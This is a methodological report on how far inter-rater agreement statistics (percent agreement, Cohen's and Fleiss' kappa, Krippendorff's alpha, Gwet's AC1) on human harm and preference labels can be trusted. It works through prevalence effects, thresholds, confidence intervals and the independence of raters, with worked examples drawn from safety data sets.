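# How much to trust agreement statistics on human safety labels

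## What does an agreement statistic on safety labels claim to show?

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge what their models write. Papers call these people annotators, labelers, coders or raters, and this report calls them raters. Their judgments include harm labels and preference comparisons. To give a harm label, a rater reads a prompt, a response or a whole conversation and marks it safe or harmful, or rates how severe the harm is. To make a preference comparison, a rater picks the best of two or more responses to the same prompt. Raters sometimes disagree, so a paper that presents a set of labels often includes an agreement statistic, which measures how often they gave the same answer. Readers tend to take a high number as a sign that the labels are sound.

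Researchers in content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts into categories, have argued over how to measure agreement since the 1950s, long before today's AI models. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe how language researchers borrowed one of their coefficients in the 1990s and soon treated it as the standard. Those who adopted the coefficient did not always consider the earlier arguments about what agreement proves.

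### Where the labels go

Leading developers still pay for human judgments. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

Developers mostly use preference comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a model after its initial training. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that can score any response. Finally, the developer tunes the main model to produce responses that score higher. Some newer methods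 skip the reward model and tune the main model directly on the comparisons.

Comparison tasks often ask raters for more than a choice between two responses. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no neutral point, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. The more than 6,400 raters judged general quality rather than harm, because NVIDIA had already filtered out potentially unsafe material.

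Researchers also use harm labels to train safety classifiers, which flag dangerous content, and as the answer key when they score models on a benchmark. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, point out that all these uses depend on the assumption that human judgments, suitably combined, are valid signals of what an AI system should do. They add that researchers rarely test this assumption, and that most of the major RLHF papers give no agreement figure.

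### One item, from instructions to final label

*WildGuard* (2024), which presents a safety classifier and a test set for such classifiers, describes its labelling closely enough to follow a single item through it. The test set began as 1,725 machine-written pairs of a prompt and a response. Suppose one pair consists of a request for a phishing email, dressed up as a scene in a novel, and a response that supplies the email and adds a warning about fraud. The pair is made up, but the steps are real:

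1. Three raters judge the pair independently. They decide whether the prompt is harmful, whether the model refused, and whether the response is harmful. "Unsure" is a permitted answer.
2. On the last question, two raters choose "harmful". One, reassured by the warning, chooses "safe".
3. **The researchers compute agreement here**, from the separate answers to all the pairs.
4. A majority vote turns the answers into a gold label, meaning a label that everyone downstream treats as correct. This pair becomes "harmful". Pairs on which no two raters matched drop out.
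5. A GPT-4 classifier labels the pair too, and where its output differs from the vote, a person takes another look.

The agreement scores at step 3, measured with Fleiss' kappa, were 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. Kappa subtracts an estimate of accidental agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. From step 4 onwards, the label doesn't show that one rater disagreed. A classifier that calls this response safe is counted as wrong, just as it would be on a pair where all three raters had agreed.

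Other teams compute agreement after filtering the scores. For each comparison, Wang and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another, and they discarded the comparison if even those were more than two points apart. They report a kappa of 0.89, using a version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and attribute it partly to this filtering. That figure is not comparable with *WildGuard*'s 0.50, because *WildGuard* computed agreement on raw answers and the tasks also differ.

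Researchers can also use finished human labels to check a model's labels. For its separate training set, *WildGuard* used GPT-4 as an automated grader, a model that labels outputs in place of people, and compared 500 of its labels with the majority vote of human raters. The two matched on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful responses. In the test set, the human raters also agreed least with one another on harmful responses.

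### Reliability is not validity

Harmfulness, unlike word count, can't be measured until someone decides what it means and builds a procedure for detecting it. Social scientists use the term "construct" for the property that a label should capture. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that labelling is a form of measurement. They say teams should therefore define the construct, turn the definition into an instrument (the instructions, the question and the answer options), apply the instrument to the items, and then examine the results.

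Reliability is the degree to which repeating the labelling gives the same result, while validity is the degree to which the labels measure the construct. Labels can be highly reliable without being valid, just as an oven thermometer that always reads twenty degrees low gives consistent readings that are all wrong.

Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar who devised one of the standard agreement coefficients, distinguishes kinds of reliability by the errors each can detect. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he defines stability as whether one rater labels the same items the same way again later. It detects only that rater's own inconsistency. Replicability is whether different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, give the same labels. It detects individual inconsistency as well as differences in how people read the items or the instructions. Accuracy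 is the match between the labels and a trusted standard, and only accuracy can reveal an error that all the raters share.

Accuracy is hard to test because a trusted standard seldom exists, and if one existed for every item, raters would be unnecessary. A gold label made by majority vote is not a substitute, because comparing raters with it largely means comparing them with themselves. Stability can be tested without an outside standard, but it is the weakest evidence of the three, and few researchers collect it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported it.

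Researchers usually test replicability. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) call it reproducibility and judge it the strongest feasible kind of reliability. They want to know whether the data reflect the quirks of the people who produced them or properties on which others could agree. If the data are replicable, a different group of raters with the same instructions should produce much the same labels. Agreement supports that prediction only under certain conditions, above all that the raters did not confer.

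### Counting matches

The simplest agreement statistic is percent agreement, the share of rater pairs, across all items, that gave the same label. With two raters, this is the share of items they labeled the same way. With three raters, each item has three pairs. All three pairs match when the raters are unanimous, and only one matches when they split two to one.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports an audit of an automated grader in which two people and a model each marked the same 1,050 prompt–response pairs as harmful or not. All three gave the same label on 948 of them, or 90.3%. Two of the three still agreed on each of the other 102, so 2,946 of the 3,150 comparisons between two raters match, or 93.5%. A paper might correctly call either percentage "agreement". Neither shows that one of the two people marked 161 responses harmful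 and the other only 103. The models' rate of harmful responses would be about 56% higher by the first person's labels than by the second's.

Percent agreement is also easy to confuse with the size of the majority. Suppose that a share *p* of a large pool of raters prefers response A, and the rest prefer response B. Draw two raters at random. Both prefer A with probability *p* × *p*, and both prefer B with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). The chance that they agree is therefore

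*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If 70% of raters choose one label and 30% choose the other, a random pair agrees only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58).

| Raters choosing the more popular answer | Chance that a random pair agrees |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

With two possible answers and a large pool of raters, the share of pairs that agree on an item cannot fall below 50%, and it rises slowly at first as the majority grows. A 70–30 split gives 58%, so a figure of 58% is compatible with a clear majority on every item, even though it is only a little higher than coin-tossing would produce. The same split gives a lower figure in a small group. If ten raters split seven to three, 24 of their 45 possible pairs agree, or 53%.

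An average of 58% could also arise in other ways. Raters might be unanimous on the easiest 16% of items and split evenly on the other 84%. Or they might all see the same better response every time but, through haste, each click the wrong button on 30% of items. Agreement would again average 58%, although nobody disagrees about which response is better. The average alone cannot separate these cases. Counts for each item would help with some of them, and asking the same raters again would help with others.

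### From agreement to trust

People who cite an agreement statistic in support of a set of labels usually reason that because the raters agree, they perceive the same property, and that the label can therefore be trusted.

*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for judging model outputs against a written safety policy, makes a typical claim based on agreement statistics. Three people used a policy from the industry consortium MLCommons to label responses, most of them to known attacks on safety training. They were unanimous on 87.7% of items on average, with a mean kappa of 0.786. The paper concludes that this "confirms the reliability of our manual labels as a target for model alignment". The average reasonably supports calling the labels reliable, though unanimity fell to 64% on one of the nine sets. Calling them a good target for alignment needs more evidence, because the labels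 must also be valid, meaning that they are right about what is harmful.

*IndicSafeEval* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an automated grader. Two native speakers scored responses in Hindi, Bengali or Marathi under the same policy and scoring guidelines as the grader. Kappa between the speakers and the grader was between 0.81 and 0.84 when responses were classed only as safe or unsafe, which the paper cites as support for using the grader in place of human raters. These figures are good evidence that the grader applies the guidelines much as people do, but both will probably miss any kind of harm that the guidelines leave out.

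Artstein and Poesio argue that when different raters consistently produce similar results, we may conclude that they have a similar understanding of the guidelines and will keep applying it consistently. They do not claim that agreement shows the labels are valid, because two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Even the conclusion about shared understanding assumes that nothing else produced the agreement, but it could have come from discussion among the raters, the removal of awkward items, or the way the coefficient is calculated.

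What agreement shows also depends on what the raters are supposed to be judging. Coyne distinguishes several jobs they might be doing. If they stand in for the designers and apply the designers' standard, agreement suggests that they have grasped that standard. If they are giving evidence about a fact, agreement suggests that they are converging on it. But if a developer recruits them to represent the public's preferences, or to decide on the public's behalf how a model should behave, there is no reason to expect agreement, and a low figure is not a flaw in the data.

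Low agreement among experts can be just as hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on mental health using a shared rubric. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical approach that explained their ratings. Three psychiatrists who shared an approach would presumably have agreed more, but their higher score would not have shown whether that approach was right.

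In an extreme, invented case, a chatbot has answered 100 questions from parents about children's medicine. Ten answers give a dose ten times too high, in a warm tone, with a reminder to call the doctor if worried. The other ninety give the correct dose, but twenty of them are curt. Three raters with no medical training, working separately, are told to mark an answer harmful if following it could hurt a child. None knows the right doses, so each judges by tone. All three mark the twenty curt answers harmful and the other eighty safe.

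The raters agree on 100% of the labels, and kappa is 1, so correcting for chance changes nothing. They even perceive the same property, but that property is politeness. They labeled all ten overdoses "safe", and every answer they labeled "harmful" is correct. A pharmacist would spot the problem within minutes, but the agreement figure gives no one a reason to call one.

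## Which coefficient is reported, and how much does the choice matter?

The three raters in the children's medicine example never disagreed, so any coefficient would have given them a perfect score. When raters disagree even occasionally, the choice of coefficient matters. In *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018) computed 20 coefficients for four data sets and found very different values for the same data. The gap can be especially wide for harm labels, because most of what a model writes is harmless and the coefficients handle lopsided data differently.

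### How the coefficients remove chance

Two raters who guess will still match on some items. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, compares these lucky matches to a gift or bonus. They raise percent agreement but carry no information about how consistently the raters can apply the labels. Nobody can pick out the lucky matches one by one, so researchers estimate their share and remove it:

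coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If raters match on 80% of items and chance would have produced 60%, the coefficient is 0.5, because they achieved 20 of the 40 percentage points possible above chance. A negative value means that they matched less often than chance would predict. The coefficient does not show whether the raters conferred.

The common coefficients for unordered labels all fit this formula but differ in how they estimate chance agreement. Suppose two raters label responses as harmful or safe, and "flagging" a response means labeling it harmful. The first rater flags a share *a* of the responses, the second flags a share *b*, and *p* is the average of *a* and *b*.

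Bennett's S, from 1954, is the simplest coefficient. It assumes that people who guess choose every label equally often, so it sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of available labels, or 1/2 with two labels. Hayes and Krippendorff object that S rises when researchers offer labels that hardly anyone uses. If raters agree on 80% of items, S is 0.60 with two labels and 0.78 with ten, even if raters never use eight of the ten. Gwet dismisses the objection, arguing that adding dummy labels to raise a score is malpractice and needs no statistical remedy. But labels can go unused without malpractice, since a list of harm categories may include a dozen kinds of harm, most of which almost never appear in the data.

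Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the raters' labels and estimates chance agreement as the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool match. This is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of pooled labels that are flags. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, uses each rater's own flag rate, *a* and *b*, so its estimate is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Pi and kappa are equal when the raters flag at the same rate. When one rater flags more than the other, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is lower, so kappa is higher. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a defect because a systematic difference between raters is a sign of unreliable labels and shouldn't improve the score. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa, which the *WildGuard* paper uses, extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, to more than two raters.

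Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With two raters and unordered labels, Krippendorff's alpha is Scott's pi plus a small adjustment for sample size. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example where two observers agree on six of ten items. Alpha is 0.095, while pi would be 0.048. With 1,000 items, the adjustment would affect only the fourth decimal place. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement statistics for language data, equates two-rater alpha with Cohen's kappa, but the two are roughly equal only when the raters use the labels at similar rates.

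Gwet's AC1 dates from the 2000s and rests on a different idea, which *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) explains. AC1 estimates how often raters guess from how evenly the labels split. If *p* is the share of items flagged, the estimate is *p*(1 − *p*) divided by 1/4, the largest value *p*(1 − *p*) can take. This treats every label as a guess if raters flag half the items, and 19% of labels as guesses if they flag 5%. Multiplying the estimate by 1/2, the chance that two guesses match, gives a chance agreement of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The reasoning is that difficult items produce both more guessing and more even splits. That link is doubtful for safety data, because a test set designed to be half harmful responses would split evenly even if every item were obvious.

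### The same 95% agreement, scored several ways

Suppose two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 responses as harmful, with 25 flagged by both. They agree that those 25 are harmful and that 925 others are safe, so their agreement is 95%. Now suppose they each flag 500 of a different 1,000 responses, with 475 flagged by both. Their agreement is again 95%.

| Statistic | Estimate of chance agreement | Score when each rater flags 50 | Score when each rater flags 500 |
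|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | 95% | 95% |
| Bennett's S | 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Scott's pi | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | nearly the same as pi | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Suppose two raters each flag 5% of responses and agree on 95% of them. Labeling at random at that rate, they would agree 90.5% of the time (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or 0.47. Under AC1, estimated chance agreement is only 9.5%, which gives (0.95 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905, or 0.94.

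A further figure makes the difference easier to understand. Agreement on the harmful class is the share of one rater's flags that the other rater confirms, averaged over the two raters. Here it is 25 out of 50, or 50%. Agreement on the safe class is 925 out of 950, or 97%. When the raters flag at equal rates, some algebra turns kappa into

(agreement on the harmful class − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

which is (0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.95, again 0.47. So when harm is rare, kappa stays close to the agreement on harmful items, while S and AC1 stay close to the overall percentage, which the safe items dominate.

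A label's prevalence, the share of items that carry it, affects all these statistics even when the raters' skill stays the same. For example, two raters might each catch 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, making their errors independently. If half the responses are harmful, the raters agree on 86% of them, kappa is 0.72 and AC1 is 0.73. If only 5% are harmful, agreement rises to 90% and AC1 to 0.88, but kappa falls to 0.41.

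All three changes are misleading as comparisons of the raters' skill across the two sets. Kappa is more useful to someone who plans to train a classifier on the flagged responses, because its fall corresponds to a real problem. The share of a rater's flags that are correct drops from 95% in the balanced set to slightly less than half in the set where harm is rare.

### A real case with fifty articles

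*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) provides an example of the prevalence problem in a data set of 50 news articles. Two trained annotators independently recorded which of nine persuasive devices each article contained. One device was the Bandwagon Effect, in which a claim gains weight because many people believe it. One annotator found it in three articles and the other in four. They agreed on 45 of the 50 articles (90%), but chance agreement was 87%, so kappa was only 0.23.

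Those counts are possible only if the annotators had a single article in common. With so few cases, one article changes kappa a lot. It would have been 0.54 if they had shared two articles and −0.07 if they had shared none.

The paper attributes the low score to kappa's sensitivity to rare categories. Kappa does have this sensitivity, but the annotators also had trouble identifying this device. After a third person reviewed the labels, the final version placed it in seven articles, so by that standard each annotator had missed at least three. AC1 would have been 0.89, and readers could not have detected the annotators' trouble from that score.

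Negativity Bias, another of the nine, shows the reverse pattern. One annotator marked it in 24 articles and the other in 11, and kappa was 0.47, about twice the Bandwagon figure. The counts imply that they agreed on only 37 articles, or 74%, and that all 11 were among the 24. Fettach and De Bie attribute the disagreement to different thresholds, and a clearer rule about how much negativity counts might resolve it. Scott's pi would be slightly lower than kappa, at 0.43, because it calculates chance agreement from the annotators' average rate rather than their separate rates.

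### Ordered scales and missing labels

Many harm scales have more than two steps, such as a severity score from 0 to 4. Two raters who give a 2 and a 3 disagree less than two who give a 0 and a 4, and weighted kappa accounts for this by counting near misses as partial agreement. With linear weights, the penalty is proportional to the distance between the ratings. With quadratic weights, it is proportional to the square of the distance, so a three-step gap is penalized nine times as heavily as a one-step gap. The 0.89 that NVIDIA's researchers reported for their preference scores is a weighted kappa.

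Alpha similarly offers a choice of rules for measuring the distance between labels. The nominal version treats every mismatch alike. The interval version squares the numerical difference, and the ordinal version measures distance by how many labels fall between two ranks. Krippendorff applies several rules to one small data set and gets 0.743 for nominal, 0.815 for ordinal and 0.849 for interval.

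The gap can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate how newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger's chances, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. The nominal alpha was 0.48 and the ordinal alpha was 0.76, because most of the conflicting ratings were only one step apart. Both are correct, so a reader needs to know which one a paper reports.

Weights can also hide the disagreement that matters most in practice. If a developer blocks every response rated above 0, a disagreement between 0 and 1 affects what users see, but one between 3 and 4 does not. The interval version of alpha penalises both equally, so it makes sense to also report agreement on whether to block the response.

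Large labelling projects rarely have every rater judge every item. Cohen's kappa, in its standard form, needs the same two raters throughout, and Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for each item. Krippendorff's alpha can use the labels from any item that has at least two. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four observers gave 12 items 41 of a possible 48 labels. One item had only one label, so the calculation used the other 40. Alpha also weights the pairs of labels so that an item with four labels counts as four labels rather than as the six pairs they form.

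Gwet's chapter recommends keeping every item that at least one rater labeled, because discarding many partly labeled items wastes information. Neither keeping nor discarding those items helps if raters skipped the ones they found hardest, because the coefficient then describes only the items they felt able to judge.

### The argument over rare cases

Researchers have argued for years over whether kappa and alpha should give low scores when nearly every item has the same label. Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, analysed 22 coefficients and described 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities that result from the coefficients' assumptions. In one of their numerical examples, which Krippendorff used in his published reply the following year, two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but they pick different people.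 They agree about the other 998, yet kappa, pi and alpha are all very slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.998.

*The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients* (Gwet, 2013) quotes Krippendorff's defence of the low scores. The doctors never agreed that anyone had the disease, so no sensible patient would accept treatment based on the test. Krippendorff therefore called the test "totally unreliable" and a score of zero "perfectly justifiable".

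Gwet says he was outraged. He argues that a coefficient of agreement should be high when people agree, and that these doctors agreed almost completely. Whether a test can detect a rare disease is a separate question that needs a different study and different statistics. He also reverses the example, so that nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor finds one healthy person, again not the same one. The doctors then agree on 998 patients who have it, but kappa and alpha are still about zero.

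The reversed example is weaker than it looks. Two doctors who wrote "ill" on every chart without examining anyone, apart from one slip each, would produce exactly the same table, so we can't tell from the 998 matches whether the doctors diagnosed carefully or labeled by habit. Krippendorff argues more generally that reliability data need enough variation. If almost every item receives the same label, there is little evidence that the labels depend on the items.

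For the same reason, the kappa of 0 doesn't establish that the test is bad. Kappa would have been 1 if the two doctors had picked the same patient, so it is fairer to say that the study had too few cases to tell. Feng and Zhao, however, do not accept that a lack of variation fully explains such low scores. They say that high agreement can occur with a low alpha even in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for sufficient information.

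Part of the dispute is about what "chance" means. In *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) object that kappa and alpha assume people label at random deliberately and as much as possible. They argue that honest raters instead guess when an item is hard, so chance agreement should depend on difficulty. Hayes and Krippendorff describe the zero point as a situation in which the labels bear no statistical relation to the items. On that reading, it is a baseline for judging data and doesn't depend on any assumption about how raters behaved.

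The two sides also define reliability differently. Krippendorff, in his notes on the ATLAS.ti software, defines it as the ability to rely on data. Feng and Zhao want to measure raters' ability to give consistent results, and they accuse him of changing the definition over the years. *We Agreed to Measure Agreement* (2018) also argues that Krippendorff disqualified alpha as a measure of agreement by redefining reliability.

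For harm labels, Krippendorff's definition seems closer to what readers need. People who use a safety data set usually care most about the harmful items, and AC1 can be 0.94 even when raters confirm only half of each other's flags. But his critics are right that alpha depends on how common harm is as well as on how consistent the raters are, so a lower alpha in one data set than in another is not, by itself, evidence of worse raters.

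### Testing the coefficients against known answers

Zhao's group tested the argument in an experiment published in 2022. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgments were right. They used 9,950 pairs of judgments to assemble 384 sessions, each with two raters and 100 items. The sessions varied in difficulty, the number of labels, and how evenly the right answers were split, from 50–50 to 99–1.

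The design let the researchers estimate how much agreement was luck. Only the two longest bars were hard to tell apart, so two people who guessed would match on the wrong bar about as often as on the right one. The researchers doubled the number of wrong matches to estimate all the lucky matches, then subtracted that total from the observed agreement. They called the result true reliability and compared each coefficient with it.

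Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation between sessions (r² = 0.84). AC1 accounted for 72%, S for 69%, and pi, kappa and alpha for only 31%. Percent agreement was too high by 13 percentage points on average, while pi, kappa and alpha were too low by 31 or 32. As the split went from 50–50 to 99–1, those three fell from about 0.37 to about 0.04, although true reliability hardly changed. Their estimates of chance agreement even tended to be higher in sessions where actual chance agreement was lower.

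This is good evidence that the random labelling in the kappa formula is a poor description of people judging bars. There are several reasons to hesitate before applying the ranking to harm:

- A bar has a length, so a wrong match could count as luck. Two raters who wrongly call an overdose safe may share a misconception, and that isn't luck. Without an answer key, nobody can separate the two.
- The participants had no idea how the answers were split. Safety raters often know that most responses are harmless and may fall into the habit of clicking "safe". That habit inflates percent agreement in a way that the experiment was not designed to detect. The researchers themselves suggest studying raters' expectations in future work.
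- The measure of success gave every item equal weight. A coefficient lost marks for reacting to the split between labels, even though users of harm labels may want a score that falls when raters can't agree on the rare class.

Another test ranked the coefficients differently. In *Inter-Rater Agreement, Data Reliability, and The Crisis of Confidence in Psychological Research* (2020), Button, Snook and Grant describe simulations they published in 2017, which compared each coefficient with d-prime. D-prime measures how well raters can tell whether a feature is present, separately from any general tendency to say yes. Kappa and phi (a correlation for yes-or-no data) tracked d-prime best, while percent agreement, pi and AC1 did much worse.

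The two studies disagree about percent agreement and AC1, and about whether kappa and pi behave alike. Each study's ranking depends on how its researchers defined good rating for the test. Both tests also rely on there being a correct answer, which is in question when people label harm.

### Thresholds

Two sets of thresholds are widely used. Krippendorff asks for an alpha of at least 0.800 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. For kappa, many researchers use a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, which runs from "slight" (up to 0.20) through "fair", "moderate" and "substantial" to "almost perfect" (above 0.80).

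The verdict can depend on which set of thresholds a researcher uses. By Landis and Koch's thresholds, *WildGuard*'s two harm scores (0.55 and 0.50) are moderate and its refusal score (0.72) is substantial. By Krippendorff's, both harm scores are too low to support even tentative conclusions, and the refusal score supports only tentative ones. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are closely related, so the difference comes almost entirely from the thresholds.

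How good the agreement is judged to be can depend just as much on the coefficient. In the example where each rater flags 50 responses, a researcher would call the agreement moderate using kappa but almost perfect using AC1. Prevalence matters too. The imaginary raters who catch 90% of harmful responses have a kappa of 0.72 on the balanced set, above the 0.667 threshold, but only 0.41 on the other set. Zhao and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds favour evenly split data for this reason.

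James notes that not everyone accepts the descriptive labels, and cites a proposal to replace fixed cutoffs with benchmarks from repeated labelling. Researchers also sometimes use the cutoffs carelessly. For example, Button and colleagues call 0.70 the "generally accepted level" and cite Landis and Koch, whose scale has no boundary at 0.70.

It would be better to choose a minimum based on the consequences of mistakes. Hayes and Krippendorff say the question is whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable for the analysis that follows. Labels with an alpha of 0.6 might be adequate for a rough comparison of two models that differ greatly, but they would be a poor basis for deciding that a model almost never gives dangerous medical advice.

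### How precise is the figure?

A coefficient comes from a sample of items, and another sample would have given a somewhat different value. A confidence interval shows the range of values compatible with the data. Hayes and Krippendorff compute one for alpha by bootstrapping. They draw pairs of judgments at random from the existing data, calculate alpha, and repeat this 10,000 times. Their newspaper example had an alpha of 0.76 and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They put the probability that the true value was below 0.80 at 95%, and that it was below 0.70 at about 1%. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, recommends a jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient with one item left out at a time, and finds that it gives much better intervals than the usual bootstrap.

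Kappa can be very imprecise in a small study. Button and colleagues describe two observers who each judged that 80 of 100 children cooperated, and who agreed on 80 of the 100. Kappa is 0.38, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.62, which runs from slight to substantial agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

When harm is rare, kappa's precision depends far more on the number of flagged items than on the total. For the two raters who each flag 50 of 1,000 responses, a standard large-sample formula gives kappa an interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.60. For the raters who each flag 500, the interval is 0.87 to 0.93. If the first pair labels another 9,000 responses and both raters call every one safe, percent agreement rises to 99.5% and AC1 to 0.99. Kappa is then 0.50, with an interval about as wide as before, because the extra labels add almost no information about how well the raters agree on harm.

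AgreeStat, Gwet's website, describes an extreme case. With two raters, some patterns of labels keep kappa's standard error above 0.31 no matter how many items the researchers add, which makes the confidence interval wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. This happens, for instance, when both raters flag one response, only one of them flags a second, and both call everything else safe. Two flagged responses are too few to assess agreement on harm with any coefficient. AgreeStat presents the problem as a reason to consider AC1, but AC1 is steady in such cases because the safe items dominate it.

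These intervals usually account only for uncertainty about which items were sampled. If two people did all the labelling, a different pair might have produced a value well outside the interval, and there would be no way to tell from the data.

### What to report when harm is rare

The most useful thing a paper can publish is the number of items that both raters flagged, that only the first flagged, that only the second flagged, and that neither flagged. Readers can then recalculate every two-rater coefficient for harmful-or-safe labels in a minute, which also helps them catch mistakes. Feng and Zhao concede that two values in an earlier paper by Feng were wrong because of a bug in a software package, and thank Krippendorff for noticing. With more than two raters, the equivalent is the number of items with no flags, one flag, two flags and so on.

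Agreement on the harmful class should be reported next, separately from agreement on the safe class, along with the share of items each rater flagged. A large difference between those shares suggests the raters use different thresholds for harm. Similar shares with low agreement on the harmful class suggest they disagree about which items are harmful. These problems call for different remedies, but a single overall coefficient can't distinguish them. Artstein, in a handbook chapter on agreement between annotators, recommends using agreement studies to explore such patterns, not merely to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

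Zhao and colleagues advise choosing at least two coefficients whose weaknesses matter least in the given situation. For rare harm, a sensible pair is alpha (with a confidence interval) and AC1. AC1 alone would be a poor choice because it can be high even when raters hardly ever agree on which responses are harmful. James mentions recent language studies that report AC1 beside kappa when the labels are very uneven, and cites a review of 591 language data sets, which found that many papers report kappa-type figures without accounting for label imbalance.

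If a random sample contains few harmful items, researchers can add responses that a classifier has flagged. This gives a more precise estimate of agreement on harm, but the coefficient then applies to the enriched sample and will usually be higher than kappa or alpha on ordinary traffic. A paper that does this should report the prevalence of harm in both, and whether the coefficient describes labels from single raters or majority votes, which are usually more stable.

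All of this fits into a few lines for the two raters who each flagged 50 responses. Both raters flagged the same 25 of the 1,000 responses, each flagged another 25 alone, and neither flagged the remaining 925. Agreement was 50% on the harmful class and 97% on the safe class. Alpha was 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.60, and AC1 was 0.94. From the counts, a reader can work out that the raters disagreed about two-thirds of the responses that either of them considered harmful, which can't be worked out from "95% agreement" alone.

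## What must be true of the coding before agreement counts as evidence?

A table of counts doesn't show how the raters reached their labels. Two raters who flagged the same 25 responses might have worked separately, using the same two-page document, or sat together comparing answers. Alpha and its confidence interval would be identical either way. Content analysts therefore place conditions on the labelling, and call labels that meet them reliability data. A coefficient computed from any other labels describes only how often those raters matched.

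### Why the written instructions have to produce the agreement

Raters can agree because each of them independently followed the same instructions, because a supervisor told them which answer the client wanted, or because they fell into the same habit. Only the instructions will carry over to the next group of raters, so only agreement that came from the instructions is a reason to expect that group to agree too. Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) write in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that the main aim of a reliability check is to test the coding protocol, meaning the instructions and procedure, rather than the people who applied it.

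Krippendorff's *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti* describes a demanding ideal in which labels are perfectly replicable, so an analyst could use the instructions in reverse to work out from a label what the rater had seen. People who download a safety data set do something similar when they read "harmful", look up the definition and picture the response. If the raters followed a rule missing from the definition, that picture will be wrong.

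Suppose the instructions tell raters to flag responses that would help someone commit a crime, but don't mention fiction. Of 1,000 responses, 100 are plainly harmful, 700 are plainly safe, and 200 contain criminal know-how inside a story. Raters who have only the instructions always agree on the plain cases, but each independently flags half of the stories. Now suppose a project lead tells one team in a meeting that these stories are always safe, and tells another team that they are always harmful.

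| Raters compared | Share each one flags | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two with only the document | 20% and 20% | 90% | 0.69 |
| Two from the "stories are safe" team | 10% and 10% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Two from the "stories are harmful" team | 30% and 30% | 100% | 1.00 |
| One from the "safe" team, one with only the document | 10% and 20% | 90% | 0.61 |
| One from each team | 10% and 30% | 80% | 0.38 |

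Both teams have an alpha of 1, although they give opposite labels to 200 responses and one team finds three times as much harm as the other. Someone who read the "safe" team's alpha would expect outsiders to reproduce its labels, but an outsider with the document reaches only 0.61 against it. The 0.69 is the figure that describes the document. Seeing it would also prompt someone to look at the disagreements and notice that the instructions need a sentence about fiction. With that sentence added, new raters could reach 1 without meeting.

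### What each condition protects against

Krippendorff says raters should work without communicating about the task. When they talk, two labels can reflect a single judgment, yet the coefficient still counts them as agreement. Correcting for chance doesn't remove such matches, because they didn't arise by chance. Discussion usually raises the coefficient, though by how much depends on what the raters discuss and when.

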